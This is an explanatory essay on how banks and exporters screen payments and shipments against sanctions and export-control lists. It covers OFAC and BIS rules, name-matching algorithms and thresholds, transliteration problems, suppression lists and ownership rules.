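# Automated sanctions and export-control screening as a test case for delegated coercion

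## What sanctions and export controls require of banks and exporters

Sanctions screening means checking customers, payments and shipments against official lists of people, companies, ships and places that the law forbids dealing with. Governments write the lists, but banks, exporters, insurers and shipping companies do the checking, mostly with software that compares names. When these firms find a match, they freeze the money or refuse the business themselves. Machines therefore now help decide whom a state coerces, and regulations, penalty notices and court judgments document much of how this works.

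### What the rules forbid

A financial sanction bars everyone under a government's jurisdiction from dealing with a target or the target's property. In the United States the main authority is the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), a Treasury office that dates from December 1950, when President Truman blocked Chinese and North Korean assets during the Korean War. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), some of its programmes name particular people and organisations, while others cover a whole government, one sector of an economy or an entire territory. OFAC lists Cuba, Iran, North Korea and the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine as the places under its broadest sanctions, and Americans may do almost no business with them. Under "secondary" sanctions, which are aimed at foreigners, a foreign bank that deals with a target of US sanctions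 can lose its accounts at US banks, so banks well outside the United States also have a reason to check names against American lists.

Export controls restrict goods, software and technology. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most of the American system and publishes the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence. A listing is narrower than a full financial sanction because BIS does not freeze bank accounts. Exporters have to check both sanctions and export-control lists, and a later section describes how.

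### Who writes the lists, and how a name gets on one

Each United Nations sanctions regime is managed by a committee of the Security Council, which publishes its own list of names. The Security Council combines these lists into one Consolidated List, and member states must carry out the measures attached to each name. The Consolidated List is fairly short, with about 1,004 entries according to an unofficial count in Sanctions Checklist's *UN Security Council Consolidated Sanctions List*. Some committees list very few names. The Central African Republic committee had 14 individuals on its list in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *No Changes Made to Central African Republic Sanctions List*.

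The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, adds names to EU sanctions lists by formal decision. *International Sanctions · December 2025* (2026), a digest by the Spanish law firm Lupicinio, describes one round that added four individuals and six entities connected with Iran's drone programme.

Britain kept two overlapping sanctions lists until 28 January 2026, when the UK Sanctions List became the only official one, according to the UK government's *Moving to a single list for UK sanctions designations, 28 January 2026*. The Foreign Office publishes this list, which covers travel, trade and transport restrictions as well as financial ones. The older list belonged to the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the UK Treasury's sanctions office. At the end of the 2024–25 financial year, it named 4,733 people, entities and ships, 2,113 of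 them because of Russia, according to Global Sanctions' *OFSI publishes annual sanctions review 2024-2025* (2025). Firms had reported £37 billion in frozen assets to OFSI.

OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* describes three steps in authorising American sanctions. Congress passed a statute, usually the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, that lets the President block foreign property. The President issues an executive order setting out criteria, and the Treasury designates people who meet them. The criteria may concern conduct, such as trafficking drugs, or status, such as holding a post in a certain government or being a close relative of someone already sanctioned. Many programmes also cover anyone who gives a target material support. OFAC publishes the designations on its website and in the Federal Register, the government's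 official journal, which printed one such notice in May (OFAC, 2026).

The names go on the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. OFAC says only that the list contains "thousands of names", including variant spellings. *Sanctions by the Numbers* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 3,135 additions by the Biden administration in 2024 and 1,764 under two administrations in 2025, excluding ships and aircraft. The Entity List grew by 523 and 183 in the same two years.

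If a sanctions entry gives little more than a common name, even a diligent bank cannot reliably tell the target from a namesake. When OFAC listed a Mexican transport company in June 2026, the entry gave the firm's city, its founding date, its number in the commercial register, the sanctions programmes concerned and the man OFAC linked it to. A bank with a similarly named customer can check the customer against these details. Older entries can have much less detail. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* reports that in July 2026 the Treasury removed 84 names, some of them more than 20 years old and without enough information for screening, and improved the details in 22 other entries.

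The lists are also incomplete by design. Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company that appears on no list is still blocked if blocked persons together own half of it or more, as when two listed people own a quarter each. BIS announced a similar "Affiliates Rule" for the Entity List in September 2025, and CNAS cites an estimate that the rule could have raised the number of restricted Chinese parties from roughly 1,300 to over 20,000. BIS put the rule off for a year that November, as part of a trade deal with Beijing.

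### The duty to screen

US law does not require anyone to screen. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, a set of answers for banks, states that they must avoid doing business with a sanctions target and block the property that must be blocked, but need not use software or scan. These duties apply to payments of any size. OFAC also does not prescribe a compliance programme. OFAC (2002) told banks that it is not a bank regulator and that its basic demand is that they not break the law.

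Strict liability is what turns this freedom into something close to a duty. It means liability for a breach without proof of intent, knowledge or negligence. In many cases OFAC can fine a firm that neither knew nor had reason to know that a deal was forbidden, although it may treat a good compliance programme as a reason for leniency. (The size of the fines, and who ends up bearing the cost of errors, comes later.)

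OFAC is more lenient with a bank that only passes on a wire transfer between other banks' customers. If one of the parties is an unlisted company owned by a listed person, and the bank has no direct relationship with the company and no reason to know who owns it, OFAC would not expect the bank to investigate and would not pursue it. The money is still legally blocked property, so the bank is relying on OFAC's choice not to enforce the rule.

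A firm under such a rule has to check everything, which a large bank cannot do by hand. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) observe that financial firms generally have to automate because of their high transaction volumes.

Banks automate screening at two points. Customer screening checks the people a bank deals with against the lists when they open an account, and again at intervals or whenever the customer's details or the lists change. It usually covers the owners of corporate customers, and often employees and suppliers. Payment screening, also called "transaction screening", checks each payment and everyone named in the payment message, including people who have never had any contact with the bank. The distinction comes from the *Sanctions Screening Guidance* of the Wolfsberg Group, an association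 of large international banks. The group regards real-time screening of cross-border payments as common practice, but thinks it may be unnecessary for domestic payments, where both banks have already checked their own customers under the same law.

### One payment, from instruction to report

Suppose a café owner in Ohio asks her bank to send $6,000 to a coffee trader in Istanbul. She passed the bank's customer screening years ago, but the bank doesn't know the trader.

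The payment message carries names, addresses, the banks along the route and a line of free text about the purpose. Before the bank commits itself to moving the money, its software compares this text, but not the amounts or dates, with the lists. To allow for misspellings, the software scores how similar two names are, using a method explained in the next section, and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. If the trader's name differs from a listed company's by a single letter, as "NVC International" differs from "NPC International" in Allen and Hatfield's test data, the software raises an alert and the payment stops.

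An alert is only a possible match. A level-1 reviewer at the bank either clears it or escalates it. OFAC recommends first checking which list produced the hit, since screening tools often search lists from other agencies, software vendors and the bank itself alongside OFAC's. The reviewer then compares the full list entry with what the bank knows about the trader. If only part of the name matches and the country and registration number differ, the listed party is probably someone else. A shared address is weak evidence of a match, since many businesses can register at the same one. Some alerts are obviously wrong, such as when a person's name resembles that of a listed ship.

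If the bank's information does not settle the matter, more specialised staff investigate the alert further in a level-2 review. They may ask for company registration papers or, for an individual, a birth certificate or driving licence. Some banks also require a second person to approve the decision. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) advised banks to discuss a payment with OFAC before blocking it, unless the match was exact or they had other information that the party was a target.

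There are three ways for the café owner's payment to end.

- The trader is not the listed company and nothing else is wrong. The bank releases the payment, late.
- The trader is the listed company. The bank must block the payment, which means freezing it in a separate interest-bearing account. Blocking is not confiscation, and ownership does not pass to the state, but nobody may use or return the money without authority. The café owner is on no list, and she cannot simply have her $6,000 back.
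- No listed person has an interest in the payment, but the deal itself is forbidden, perhaps because the coffee is bound for North Korea. The bank then rejects the payment. As OFAC describes it, the bank declines to process the transfer and returns it.

Shipping companies must likewise keep a package in which a blocked person has an interest, but may have to return one that was only going to an embargoed place.

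A bank that blocks or rejects a payment must report it to OFAC within 10 business days. The regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Records and recordkeeping requirements*, requires the report to include the parties, the value, the legal authority for the action and copies of the payment instructions. The bank must also include blocked property in a yearly report. As the regulation is worded, a bank must report a rejection only if processing the payment would have broken the rules. It need not report a payment that it held for a week and then released, or one that it rejected out of caution alone. OFAC therefore routinely hears about denials that firms believe the law required, but much less about other refusals and delays.

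Screening can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert or a block on someone who is not the listed person. If the coffee trader is an unrelated firm with a similar name, the alert was a false positive even if a reviewer cleared it the same afternoon. Blocking the firm would be a far more serious error. A false negative is a listed person whom the software or the reviewer lets through. The software may have failed to match a variant spelling to the list, or the reviewer may have cleared a correct alert. False negatives are harder to discover because there is no wrongly flagged customer to complain.

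### Who decides what

The work divides roughly as follows, with the American rules as the model.

| Decision | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Whom to put on the list, and what the listing forbids | The state |
| Which lists to load, which data to screen and how similar is similar enough | The firm |
| Whether a given name reaches that level of similarity | The software, by the firm's settings |
| Whether the person behind an alert is the listed person | The firm's reviewers, sometimes after asking OFAC |
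| Whether a true match calls for blocking or rejecting | The state in its regulations; the firm applies them |
| Whether correctly blocked money may move | The state, by licence |

The software decides more cases than it appears to, because no reviewer sees a payment that falls below the alert threshold. Many firms also keep what OFAC calls a "false hit list" of parties that set off alerts but were cleared after a thorough review. The software then typically suppresses further alerts on those parties. OFAC accepts the practice as common and legitimate.

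If OFAC suspects that certain transactions involve a blocked person, it may give banks criteria for spotting them and require the banks to notify it before processing any. Usually, though, no official looks at the café owner's payment before the bank stops it. The bank itself judges whether the trader is the company the state has targeted.

Delegated coercion here means that a state orders that someone be denied money, goods or services, and private firms and their software carry out the denial. The term is neutral. A government that wants to keep a listed arms dealer out of the banking system has little choice but to work through banks, since they hold the accounts and see the payments. In OFSI's view, effective sanctions also spare legitimate activity and avoid needless costs for those who implement them.

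Some refusals are hard to classify under the definition. Banks may keep internal "grey lists" of parties they consider risky but no government has named. They may also refuse lawful business to avoid any chance of a breach, which is known as over-compliance. No state ordered these refusals, but the person refused may be unable to tell them from refusals that a state did order.

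## How software compares a name with a sanctions list

Screening software compares the text of a name in a payment or customer file with the names on a sanctions list. It calculates how similar two records are, but cannot establish who a person is. Most systems follow roughly the same steps. They clean the text, select the list entries worth comparing, score how similar each pair of names is, and raise an alert if the score reaches a threshold. If both records include a birth date, a nationality or an identity number, the software may use these to raise or lower the score.

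### Cleaning the text and choosing candidates

Cleaning removes differences unrelated to identity. The software converts both names to capitals, deletes punctuation and accents, and expands or strips common abbreviations. For their test data, Allen and Hatfield took Mellat Insurance Company from OFAC's lists and paired it with a variant of its own name, "Mellat Ins. Co.", and with an invented company, "Mellot Insurance Corp." If the software removes only the full stops and then counts differing letters, the variant scores 0.54 out of 1 and the invented company 0.79, because the abbreviations remove eleven letters from the variant. If it also spells out "Ins." and drops "Company", "Co." and "Corp.", the variant scores 1.00 and the invented company 0.94.

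Words that many companies share raise the scores. On the same letter count, GOLDSTREAM and GOLDSTEIN score 0.70, but they score 0.86 when PROPERTIES is added to both. A rule in Oracle's *Entity Matching Rules*, a manual for its screening product, removes common company words before comparing names. It then requires an 80 per cent character match, the same first three letters and the same code for the sound of the first word. The manual gives GOLDSTREAM PROPERTIES LTD and GOLDSTEIN PROPERTIES INC as an example of a match under this rule. A rule this tolerant will catch a listed company whose name a clerk has mistyped, but it will also stop some unrelated companies.

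Next the software has to decide which entries to compare. If a bank handles a million payments a day, each naming four parties, checking every party against 10,000 listed names would take 40 billion comparisons a day. Software therefore looks names up in an index first. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes the index at OpenSanctions, an organisation that merges sanctions lists and other watchlists into one database. The index covers passport numbers, tax numbers, phone numbers and short runs of letters from each name. With runs of three letters, RASHID breaks into RAS, ASH, SHI and HID, and RASHEED into RAS, ASH, SHE, HEE and EED. The two names share RAS and ASH, so a search for one can retrieve the other.

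Computer scientists call this step "blocking", a different sense from the sanctions term for freezing property. OpenSanctions discards any pair of records that share no indexed feature before it scores the rest. If the software discards the correct match for a listed person at this step, lowering the alert threshold will not recover it, because the match was never scored.

### Four ways of measuring similarity

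A paper hosted by Microsoft sorts name-matching methods into four types: codes shared by names that sound alike, tables of known variants, counts of the edits needed to turn one spelling into another, and statistical models. Commercial products often combine several types.

Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. To put it on a scale from 0 to 1, the software divides by the length of the longer name and subtracts the result from 1:

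similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ letters in the longer name)

Turning RASHID into RASHEED takes two edits, replacing the I with an E and adding another E. The longer name has seven letters, so the similarity is 1 − 2/7, or 0.71. RASHAD is a different name, but it is only one edit away from RASHID and scores higher, at 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

Jaro-Winkler similarity looks at how many letters two names share in roughly the same place, and gives extra credit for a common beginning. The calculation has two parts:

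Jaro = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) ÷ 3

Jaro-Winkler = Jaro + 0.1 × p × (1 − Jaro)

Here a and b are the lengths of the two names, and m is the number of matching letters. Two identical letters match only if their positions differ by no more than half the length of the longer name, rounded down, minus one. The letter t is half the number of matching letters that come in a different order, and p is the number of identical opening letters, up to a maximum of four. The usual weight is 0.1.

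RASHID and RASHEED share five letters (R, A, S, H and D) in the same order, so their Jaro score is (5/6 + 5/7 + 1) ÷ 3, or 0.849. They also share their first four letters, which raises their Jaro-Winkler score to 0.91. RASHAD shares the same five letters with RASHID but is one letter shorter than RASHEED, so it scores higher against RASHID, with a Jaro score of 0.889 and a Jaro-Winkler score of 0.93.

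Soundex reduces a name to a code for its sound. It dates from the 1910s and works best on English surnames. GoldPoint Systems' software manual *Soundex and Name Matching* describes a program that converts both the customer's name and the sanctioned name. The program puts the text into capitals, removes numbers and special characters, keeps the first letter of each word, and drops later vowels and some other letters. In the standard scheme, it then replaces the remaining consonants with digits, using the same digit for letters that sound similar, and pads the code to four characters. RASHID, RASHEED and RASHAD all become R230, with 2 for S and 3 for D.

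Token methods work with whole words, called tokens. Token-sort matching puts the words of each name in alphabetical order before counting edits, so KHALID RASHID and RASHID KHALID score 1.00. Token-set matching finds the words the two names share and builds three strings: the shared words alone, the shared words plus the rest of the first name, and the shared words plus the rest of the second. It then compares each pair of strings and keeps the highest score.

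A short name therefore scores 1.00 whenever all its words occur in a longer one. This helps with people whose documents don't all give the same number of names, since KHALID RASHID matches KHALID MAHMUD RASHID perfectly. Unfortunately, if a payment identifies the recipient only as KHALID, that name also matches KHALID MAHMUD RASHID perfectly.

### Setting the threshold

The table compares three names that might appear in a payment with the listed name RASHID.

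| Name in the payment | Relation to RASHID | Levenshtein | Jaro-Winkler | Soundex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASHEED | Another spelling | 0.71 | 0.91 | R230 |
| RACHID | Another spelling, common in French | 0.83 | 0.91 | R230 |
| RASHAD | A different name | 0.83 | 0.93 | R230 |

At a Jaro-Winkler threshold of 0.90, the software flags all three names, including the innocent Mr Rashad's. At 0.92, it flags only Mr Rashad and misses the listed man under either of his other spellings. At 0.95, it flags none of them. RASHAD also outscores RASHEED on the Levenshtein scale, so no threshold on either scale catches RASHEED without also catching RASHAD. Soundex gives all three names the same code.

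Adding a first name to each record raises the scores but doesn't solve the problem. The Jaro-Winkler score against the listed name KHALID RASHID is 0.96 for KHALID RASHEED and 0.97 for KHALID RASHAD. Both exceed a threshold of 0.95, which neither surname reached alone.

Allen and Hatfield found the same weakness in a larger test. They compared each of 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses with a true variant and with a similar-looking string that wasn't a variant. Four matching methods (Levenshtein, Jaro-Winkler, token sort and token set) gave both kinds of string similar average scores. The researchers made the test deliberately hard by having a language model, GPT-4o, propose subtle variations. They also left out the names of individuals and covered only ten countries, mostly English-speaking and western European. Their result therefore applies to difficult cases. Most payments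 are easier to screen because the parties' names don't resemble any on a list.

Lowering a threshold catches more listed people and stops more innocent ones, and raising it does the opposite. A better algorithm improves the terms of this trade, but for any given algorithm someone has to pick a point on it. In screening for trade, most customers choose 80 per cent, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, a help page for its denied-party screening product. The number means little without the algorithm behind it. At 0.80, Jaro-Winkler would raise an alert for RASHEED and Levenshtein would not. Products that run several algorithms and keep the highest score produce still more alerts at the same setting, because an extra algorithm can raise the final score but never lower it. (How firms weigh the cost of one error against the other is the subject of a later section.)

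### OFAC's own search tool

OFAC has offered a free public search page, Sanctions List Search, since 2011. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool* preserves FAQ 249 as it stood before a 2021 upgrade, when the search tool calculated two scores using the Jaro-Winkler and Soundex algorithms. The tool first compared the entire name with each full name on the lists, using Jaro-Winkler. It then split the name into parts, compared each part with the parts of listed names using both algorithms, and combined the results into a composite score. Users saw the higher of the two scores.

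The compliance-software company Salv works through a similar calculation for "shehadeh rafiq deha" and "shehadeh rafik". Comparing the whole names gives a score of 0.93. Comparing them part by part gives 1.00 for "shehadeh" and about 0.92 for "rafiq" and "rafik", while "deha" has no counterpart.

The January 2021 upgrade added a third algorithm, which OFAC's *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search* (2021) does not name. It is probably edit distance, since Allen and Hatfield mention that alongside the other two. OFAC warned that search results might change and advised users to repeat any tests they had run on the old version. It also told them they use the free service at their own risk.

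Only the name affects the score in OFAC's search tool. Users can also search by identity number, but the tool returns only exact matches, so OFAC suggests searching with and without hyphens. The tool is meant for people looking up individual names, and OFAC asks firms not to connect automated systems to it. In June 2026, OpenSanctions added an imitation of the tool that firms can use in their own screening. Its *Tuning the matching algorithm* describes reverse-engineering the scoring from OFAC's FAQ and adjusting it to behave like the live tool. The imitation can also subtract points when the country or date of birth differs.

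A slider on OFAC's page sets the minimum score, and OFAC notes that it starts at 100, which returns only exact matches. Someone who types RASHEED and leaves the slider alone will not find a man OFAC lists only as RASHID. OFAC (2014) says it cannot recommend a particular threshold because "each search has its own unique set of facts", and that users must choose one based on their own risk assessments and compliance practices.

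OFAC has good reasons not to set a single match threshold for every firm. A bank with many customers from the Gulf and a bank in rural Ohio face different risks, and evaders could use an official threshold to work out how much to misspell a name. But under strict liability, a firm can break the law by letting one prohibited payment through, whatever threshold it chose. OFAC has also become less willing to help with individual cases. In its older guidance on name matches, it told firms to call a hotline if they found several similarities. Since September 2026, OFAC has stated that it "does not confirm potential matches or false positives", though the hotline still takes questions about the guidance.

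### Names from Arabic, Cyrillic and Chinese

Many listed people write their names in a non-Latin script, but international payment messages generally use Latin letters. A passport office, a bank clerk and a sanctions official may each convert the same name differently, so the software can miss a listed person whose name is spelled one way on the list and another way in the payment. It can also stop the wrong person, because different names in the original script can end up with the same Latin spelling.

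The name RASHID can cause both false matches and missed matches. Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, and Latin spelling has no settled way of showing long ones. The Arabic names Rashīd, with a long second vowel, and Rāshid, with a long first vowel, both commonly become RASHID, so two men with different names in Arabic can match perfectly in a payment system. Rashīd also becomes RASHEED, or RACHID in countries where French is widely used. The compound names ABD AL RAHMAN and ABDULRAHMAN are the same name, but one spelling has three words and the other has one, so a token method finds no word in common.

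The Latin spelling of a Cyrillic name depends largely on which conversion table an official used. A Russian woman whom newspapers call Yulia may have IULIIA in her passport. The two spellings score 0.67 on Levenshtein and 0.82 on Jaro-Winkler. Soundex gives them different codes because it always keeps the first letter. The passport system also writes Е, Ё and Э all as E, so some names that differ in Russian look identical in Latin script. People from Ukraine may have both a Ukrainian and a Russian form of their name, such as Volodymyr and Vladimir. A later section describes a case in which Bank of Scotland's screening missed a match because of a spelling variant.

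Chinese produces false positives on a larger scale. Pinyin, the mainland's official system, spells out the sound of each character, and passports and payment messages omit the tone marks. The names 王伟 and 王薇 both become WANG WEI, as do many others. Every algorithm described above gives such a pair a perfect score. But a surname spelled ZHANG in mainland documents is often spelled CHEUNG in Hong Kong, and those two spellings score only 0.50 on Levenshtein and 0.70 on Jaro-Winkler. They also share no run of three letters, so an index built on such runs could miss the pair before scoring began.

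Comparing names in their original script would avoid some of this. OFAC includes names in non-Latin characters in its fuller data files, and a bank that has a customer's Chinese identity card can check the characters directly. For a payment, the bank may have only the Latin version. Smith and colleagues found that in 3.83 per cent of the record pairs they studied, one name was in Latin letters and the other was not, so a system that cannot transliterate would miss about one pair in 25. This figure understates the difficulty because it leaves out pairs like RASHID and RASHEED, in which both names are in Latin letters.

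### Birth dates, identity numbers and two men named Khalid Mehmood

A Jaro-Winkler score measures how similar two names are, so a score of 0.93 does not mean that the two records have a 93 per cent chance of belonging to the same person. Even identical names may be weak evidence if thousands of people share them. Some products account for how common a name is. ComplyAdvantage's *How the Search Algorithm Works*, a manual for one of them, reports that an exact match on "Muhammad Ali" scores only 34 out of 100. A matching country raises the score to 67, and a matching year of birth to 95. An exact match on the rarer name "Concetta Fierravanti-Wells" scores 98 by itself.

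RegressionV1, the matcher that OpenSanctions long used in production, compares two records on 18 features, including overlapping words, Levenshtein distance, sound, dates and identity numbers. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to get a total z, and converts z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z). This method is called logistic regression. Because everything goes into one sum, strong agreement on some features can outweigh a contradiction on another.

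Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men named Khalid Mehmood. One has an address in Lahore and a father named Muhammad Khan, and the other has an address in Attock and a father named Haji Muhammad. Their national identity numbers also differ. RegressionV1 nevertheless gave the pair a match score of 0.98. A human reader can tell from the identity numbers that they are different men, because Pakistan gives each citizen a unique number. Smith and colleagues point out that a method cannot get this case right unless it can reason about conflicts between particular fields.

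Confusing these two men would merge their files, and a bank could then attribute one man's details to the other. It would not in itself stop an innocent person, because both men are on the list. But the name of a third Khalid Mehmood, who is on no list, would match both entries perfectly. The matcher typically fails by accepting wrong pairs like this one. In tests by Smith and colleagues, it found more than 99 per cent of the true matches, but about 15 per cent of the pairs it accepted were wrong.

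OpenSanctions' *How LLMs are changing screening* gives another example, from its records of politicians. Two Austrian records described substitute members of municipal councils, one in Schlins and one in Schruns. The job titles were identical except for the village names, which differ by two letters. The structured comparison scored the pair at 0.97, although the records belonged to different people.

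Records of the same person often contradict each other, so software that subtracts points for every contradiction, or rejects any pair with one, can miss true matches. Smith and colleagues found 12,453 true matches in which both records gave a country and the countries did not overlap. Rejecting every pair with different countries would lose all of these. A person may have two nationalities, or one list may record where he was born and another where he lives. A conflict between two numbers of the same kind, such as two Pakistani identity numbers, should count far more than a conflict between countries, but software can only apply this distinction if the records state what kind of number each one is.

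### Suppression lists

Suppose Mr Rashad's name sets off an alert against the same list entry every month when his salary arrives. A reviewer has already established that he is someone else. To avoid repeating the review, the bank puts him on its false hit list, also known as a suppression list, "good-guy" list or white list.

The safety of a rule that suppresses false alerts depends on exactly what the bank records. A safer rule names one customer and one list entry, and records that this account holder, with this date of birth, is not that listed person. The software still raises an alert if someone else called Rashad opens an account, or if OFAC lists another Rashid. If the rule instead tells the software to ignore the name RASHAD, the bank would also miss a listed person who uses that name.

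Even a careful rule can go out of date. The government may add an alias or a new birth date to the entry, the customer may change his details, or the authorities may list the customer himself. The bank needs to reopen its suppressed alerts whenever any of this happens. The reviewer may also have been wrong in the first place. The software then repeats the mistake on every later payment and nobody sees an alert, whereas without a suppression list the mistake would let one payment through and the bank would have another chance to notice it at the next.

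Banks can also leave parts of the official list out of the comparison. OFAC marks some aliases as "weak" because they are so general that they would set off many false alerts, and it lets firms exclude them after considering the risk. A firm that misses a listed person this way has still broken the law. But according to OFAC's *Will I be penalized for processing an unauthorized transaction*, it will generally not face a civil penalty if the weak alias was the only sign that the transaction involved a sanctions target, the people handling it had no other reason to know, and the firm maintains a rigorous compliance programme. In this narrow case, OFAC has told firms in advance that it accepts some missed matches to reduce false alerts.

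### Old and incomplete entries

Screening software can compare only the details that a list contains, and these are often few. In the data that Smith and colleagues assembled from 293 sources, the median record had five completed fields, and fewer than 14 per cent of records gave any alias. Those sources include registers of politicians and companies, so the figures describe watchlists in general rather than the SDN List.

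Outdated entries make this worse. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries* describes a first round of 76 removals in May 2026, before the July round mentioned earlier. The May round removed dead people, scrapped ships, members of defunct criminal networks, and people listed more than ten years ago without enough identifiers for screening. The July round included 36 people who had died and 33 Iraq-related entities dating from 1991 or 1992, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. An alert on a dead person's entry is almost certain to be a false positive, unless it concerns dealings with the person's estate. Banks had been screening for some of these names for over 30 years.

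The U.S. Treasury also found 18 sets of duplicates, in which it had listed the same person or property more than once. A customer with a similar name could set off two alerts, and a suppression rule tied to the first entry would not cover the second.

Meanwhile, the list has been growing faster. The Treasury counts 880 new listings in 2017, less than a third of the 2024 figure, and each new name makes false matches with unrelated people more likely. Businesses have told the Treasury that they spend heavily on checking low-risk matches, which leaves fewer resources for finding serious evasion. The Treasury is adding birth dates and identity numbers to old entries. This will help banks check their own customers, whose birth dates they usually know. It will help less with payments to other people, because the payment message usually gives a name and address but no date of birth.

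## How exports and computing services are screened

Exporters run the same kind of name search as banks, but a shipment can break the law even if the search finds no matches. The exporter also has to know what the goods are, where they will end up and what the buyer will do with them. For advanced AI chips, an American rule that took effect in November 2026 extends these questions to the buyer's customers.

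### One shipment, from catalogue to port

Suppose a manufacturer in Ohio sells 40 pressure sensors to a distributor in Malaysia, which says that a food factory will use them.

The manufacturer starts by classifying the sensors. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, include a list of controlled items called the Commerce Control List. Pressure sensors have an entry because some of them can monitor gas in a uranium-enrichment plant. A sensor's materials and accuracy determine whether it falls under the entry. The rule is fixed, but the manufacturer's own engineers apply it, and they can ask BIS for a ruling if they are unsure. Most everyday goods have no entry and fall into a catch-all class called EAR99.

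Fixed rules also govern the destination check. A published chart shows which destinations require a licence for each type of control, and software can look up the answer. Checking the end use takes more judgement. Even an EAR99 sensor needs a licence if the manufacturer knows it is going to a nuclear weapons programme, and no chart shows how a sensor will be used. Someone at the firm has to consider whether a food factory plausibly needs 40 sensors of this precision.

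The manufacturer then checks the distributor, the factory, the freight forwarder and anyone else involved against the Consolidated Screening List, a free Commerce Department search tool that combines lists from the Commerce, State and Treasury departments. The tool offers fuzzy matching, so a similarity score determines which names a reviewer sees. The reviewer has to look up the original list because the consequences differ by list. If the distributor is on the SDN List, the sale cannot go ahead. If it is on the Entity List, the manufacturer may need a licence. If it is on the Unverified List, which names parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm, the manufacturer must first get a signed statement from the buyer. A firm that treats every true match as a ban will turn away some lawful business.

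BIS also publishes warning signs, which it calls "red flags". For example, a buyer may turn down the installation and training that usually come with a machine, or give a freight forwarder's address as the final destination. Software can search for some of these signs, but staff have to decide whether the buyer's explanation is good enough.

If the sale needs a licence, the manufacturer applies to BIS, which can consult the State, Defense and Energy departments. An official therefore judges the sale before it happens, which is rare for payments.

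For most goods worth more than $2,500, and for goods that need a licence, the exporter or its agent then files a description of the shipment in the government's Automated Export System. The system checks the entries for gaps and contradictions and returns a confirmation number for the carrier. The number shows only that the system accepted the form, and the export may still be unlawful.

US Customs and Border Protection runs the filings through its Automated Targeting System, which compares them with enforcement records and with patterns that officials consider suspicious, and ranks shipments by risk. An officer chooses which shipments to examine. If the Malaysian distributor shares an address with a firm that once sent sensors to Iran, the officer can hold the box, open it and ask BIS whether the contents needed a licence. The government then releases the sensors, detains them while it investigates,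 or seizes them.

### How often customs holds the wrong shipment

Judging the accuracy of this targeting would require knowing how many exports the software flagged, how many of them were held by officers, how long they were held, and how many were released without a violation being found. There may be no public official figures for any of these. Seizure totals are a poor substitute because they count only the cases in which officials believed they were right. Even a count of releases would be ambiguous, since an officer may release an export because the suspicion was mistaken or because the evidence was insufficient.

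The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that an electronic export filing takes 3 minutes and a licence application takes 29.7 minutes. A request to change or remove an Entity List or Unverified List entry (covered in a later section) takes an estimated 15 hours. These figures measure only the time spent on forms, and a shipment can wait at a port for much longer. Without figures on detentions, outsiders cannot compare the accuracy of export targeting with that of bank screening.

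### Why a name search cannot find an unlisted subsidiary

Suppose the distributor is called Selat, and both OFAC and BIS have listed a Chinese optics maker called Orion. Orion owns 60 per cent of Bukit, a holding company in Singapore, and Bukit owns 50 per cent of Selat. Nobody has listed Bukit, Selat or any of their other shareholders. (All three companies are invented.)

The screening software compares SELAT with ORION. The two names have no letters in common, so they score 0 on both Levenshtein and Jaro-Winkler, and no usable threshold would raise an alert. A better algorithm would not help, because Selat is a different company with its own address and registration number. The link is in the shareholder records of Malaysia and Singapore, if those records are public and up to date. To find it, exporters have to search company registers, buy ownership data or ask Selat.

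Under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, Selat is blocked because Bukit owns 50 per cent of it, and Bukit is itself blocked because a blocked company, Orion, owns at least half of it. OFAC does not multiply the two stakes, which would give Orion an interest of only 30 per cent in Selat. If Orion sold 11 per cent of Bukit, it would be left with 49 per cent, and both companies would fall outside the rule without any change to a sanctions list. An exporter using ownership data from before the sale would then refuse a customer it could lawfully serve. If Orion later bought the shares back, an exporter using data collected between the sale and the repurchase could serve a blocked customer.

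The Entity List currently works differently. BIS treats a listed company and its unlisted subsidiary as "legally distinct", so the listing does not automatically reach the subsidiary. The law firm Blank Rome notes that an exporter dealing with such a subsidiary should still look for signs that it will pass the goods to its parent. According to Kharon, a company that sells risk data, BIS guidance also warns that using an affiliate as a front for a listed company would probably break the rules. For the Ohio manufacturer, then, Orion's stake in Selat would be a reason to ask questions, but the Entity List would not by itself require a licence. (OFAC's block would still stop the sale.)

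The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 replaced this approach with a 50 per cent test like OFAC's. It covered both the Entity List and the Military End-User List, which names companies that BIS links to foreign armed forces (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025). Exports to Selat would have needed the same licences as exports to Orion. An exporter that knew a customer had a listed owner, but not the size of the stake, would have had to find out or apply for a licence. Under the older approach, an exporter that can't find out has more room to go ahead.

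The rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it. In exchange, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, China suspended rare-earth export controls it had announced in October 2025. BIS has since extended the one-year suspension to 10 January 2027. The rule can return without a new decision because, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, the original order provided for the amendments to go back into the regulations once the suspension ended.

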